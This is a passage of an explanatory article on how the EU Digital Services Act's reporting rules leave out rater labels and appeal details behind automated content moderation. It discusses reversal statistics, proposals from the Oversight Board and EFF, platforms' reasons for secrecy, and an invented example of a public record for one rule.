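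- **Error rates:** At least once a year, platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must do so every six months and give figures for each official EU language.
- **Appeals:** Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, including when the platform has rejected their report about someone else's post. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform can't leave them entirely to software.
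- **Outside settlement:** Users can take a dispute to an independent certified body, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform pays its fees if the user wins. Its decision does not bind the platform.

Small companies are exempt from all of this except the duty to give the author reasons.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard reporting templates, which platforms have had to use since July 2025. Platforms must report each automated system's accuracy, precision and recall, and describe how they calculated the figures. They need to describe differences between demographic groups only "where possible".

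The templates also cover the number of moderators for each language, and their qualifications, training and support. But the sections on staff and automated tools have no field for who labelled the training data, what question they answered, how often they disagreed or how the company combined their labels. A platform could report 95% accuracy after comparing its model's decisions with those of a single reviewer, or with the majority decision of five. It should state which comparison it used when it describes its method, but it doesn't have to publish the labels needed to repeat the calculation.

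The language figures also cover only the official languages of EU countries, so a European who posts in Arabic won't find an error rate for that language. According to leaked Meta documents cited in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an EFF post (York and McSherry, 2026), the company's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. The post also cites a 2025 report that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili datasets, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke those languages. The number of moderators who speak a language wouldn't reveal these labelling errors.

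Researchers studying systemic risks in the EU can apply for data that the largest platforms don't publish. If a national regulator approves the request, the platform must provide the data or object within 15 days that disclosure would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. A platform that objects must suggest an alternative, and the regulator then decides. Researchers might be able to get raters' labels this way, but they would first have to show why they need them.

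### What reversals can and can't tell outsiders

Platforms reverse a large share of the decisions that users challenge. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), they had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed since the law took effect. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, analysed the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Of 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome, platforms reversed 39.1% in full or in part, but the rates varied widely:

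| Service | Complaints | Reversed in full or in part |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Amazon | 0.43 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 11.8% |

The reversal rate is a poor measure of error, although Maynard calls it the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate". People choose which decisions to appeal, so the rate can't be applied to decisions that nobody appealed. A reversal may also mean only that two reviewers disagreed. Suppose 60% of a platform's reviewers would remove a borderline post. If one reviewer removes it and another, chosen at random, hears the appeal, the decision has a 40% chance of being reversed even if both apply the rule carefully.

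A low rate is just as ambiguous, because YouTube may have made better decisions in the first place, received weaker complaints or been reluctant to reverse its decisions. It also reported about 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly filing unfounded complaints, more than 90% of the total for all the platforms. Without a sample of the complaints, outsiders can't tell whether the people suspended were abusing the system or had a different view of the rule.

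Decisions by outside bodies are better evidence, because the platform isn't judging itself. The European Commission says these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Maynard found that 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes decided across the largest platforms in the second half of that year went against the platform. Courthouse News reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, sided with users in more than three quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings. These figures cover different platforms and periods, so they don't show a trend. The cases are also highly selected, with only about one outside dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints.

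In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms rather than in response to reports of illegal content. Most disputes are therefore about a company's policy and how its reviewers read it, so the missing information about raters matters more.

Appeals could help a platform improve its model and its rules, but the reporting templates include only the number of reversals, not whether the platform then retrained the model or clarified the policy. Retraining on successful appeals can introduce a new bias. Suppose a model wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two communities, and users appeal 20% of the removals in one and 5% in the other. Even if reviewers get every appeal right, the model receives 200 corrections from the first community and 50 from the second. A platform can reduce this bias by also reviewing a random sample of removals that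 nobody appealed.

### What the Oversight Board and EFF propose

The Oversight Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system. On 1 October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research that would use this access and lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board invited comments on when to send cases to people, how to explain decisions and handle appeals, and how to test and audit the models. It did not specifically ask whose judgements should determine the right answers in those tests. Because the Board's access is confidential, the public will be able to check its conclusions only against the evidence it is free to publish.

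In one response, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against antisemitism, warned that models may miss coded language, such as a juice box emoji that stands for Jews, and that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings. Error rates by language would reveal neither problem, so an outsider would also need results by type of content and size of account.

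York and McSherry recommend that companies use automation to help moderators rather than replace them, say when and how they use it, and audit it for bias, especially in low-resource languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones. They also want companies to let users add context to appeals, have people decide those appeals, publish the results of regular human rights assessments, and audit outside vendors. The vendor audits could be particularly useful, because contractors often employ the people who label data. However, York and McSherry don't say that companies should publish these audits or the labels.

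Their last two recommendations are that lawmakers should not require automated moderation or dictate design choices to favour or disfavour particular expression. A law requiring platforms to publish labels would be compatible with both, since each company could still choose its own rules and models.

### Reasons for withholding the records

Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* says that platforms have often refused to give details of their automated moderation or made misleading statements about it. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, but these apply much more to some records than to others.

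Platforms have a good reason to keep exact thresholds and lists of banned terms private, because people could use them to evade moderation. A spammer who knew that nobody reviews posts scoring below 0.8 could reword a message until it scored 0.79. Resnick and colleagues also warn that people may change their behaviour once a classifier is in use, so its earlier test results may no longer apply. But it is hard to see how a spammer could exploit the number of raters from a targeted group, the rule for breaking ties or the share of appeals that succeeded. Sample posts are a harder case because they show spammers where the limits are, but honest users need to know the limits too. A platform could publish older examples and hold back recent ones. X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes even though people try to manipulate the programme.

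A few demographic details can identify a rater from a small group, even under a pseudonym. To protect raters' privacy, a platform could publish only whether each rater belongs to the group targeted by the content, with the rater's consent, and let approved researchers study finer categories on a secure system. Hiding the data on every small group would also protect raters, but it would conceal how the model treats the people most likely to be outvoted.

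Cost is a weaker reason for a large platform. It already has the individual labels unless it deletes them, and five labels for each of 100,000 posts make a table of only 500,000 rows. Staff would need time to check the table for personal data and explain it. New ratings also cost money, but a large platform can afford to have crowd workers rate its contested posts. Trained moderators would cost considerably more. A volunteer forum might struggle to afford any of this and could reasonably publish just its rules, vote counts and appeal results.

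### A public record for one disputed rule

The invented record below shows what a platform could publish about a rule on one slur without naming any rater or revealing the model's threshold.

| Date | Published entry |
|---|---|
| 1 March | **Rule, version 1:** "Slurs are not allowed unless the author uses them in an empowering way." |
| 20 March | **Ratings:** Sixty raters, 12 of them from the targeted group, answered "Does this post break the rule?" for 400 posts. Each post received ten labels, two from group members. Raters did not see the surrounding conversation. |
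| 1 April | **Combining rule:** Six or more "yes" votes count as a violation. This applied to 280 posts. Group members answered "yes" 40% of the time and other raters 70%. |
| 15 April | **Model test:** On new posts, the model's decisions matched 57% of group members' labels and 76% of other raters' labels. |
| 1 September | **Appeals:** The model had removed 5,000 posts. Authors appealed 600 removals, and reviewers reversed 270, including 210 because the use was empowering. |
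| 15 September | **Random check:** Panels of three reviewed 300 removals that nobody had appealed and found 45 to be wrong. |
| 1 October | **Rule, version 2:** The platform added: "Friendly use and self-description count as empowering, even without an explanation. Using a slur to insult someone is never allowed." Two of the six community groups it consulted objected, and their statements are attached. |
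| 15 November | **New test:** After raters had relabelled the posts with the conversation visible, and engineers had retrained the model, its decisions matched 72% of group members' labels and 78% of other raters' labels. It missed 9% of insults aimed at a person, up from 6%. |

Outsiders could use this record to estimate how many mistakes the appeals missed. In the random check, 15% of unappealed removals were wrong. At that rate, about 660 of all 4,400 unappealed removals were mistakes, with a margin of error of about 180. Adding the 270 reversals brings the model's total to roughly 930 wrongful removals, of which appeals corrected fewer than a third.

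They could also question the revision. It brought the model closer to the group's judgements but let through more direct insults, and the two objecting organisations might think the closer match doesn't justify that. The platform changed the wording, showed raters the conversation and retrained the model before the new test, so no one can tell from the record how much each change contributed.

Outsiders could also check the individual labels, which the platform would publish with the April entry. Suppose both group members had voted "no" on 90 of the 280 posts that counted as violations. This wouldn't prove that the majority was wrong, because two other members of the group might have voted differently on some of those posts. But it would have given outsiders grounds to ask for more ratings from the group in April, before the model had removed 5,000 posts.
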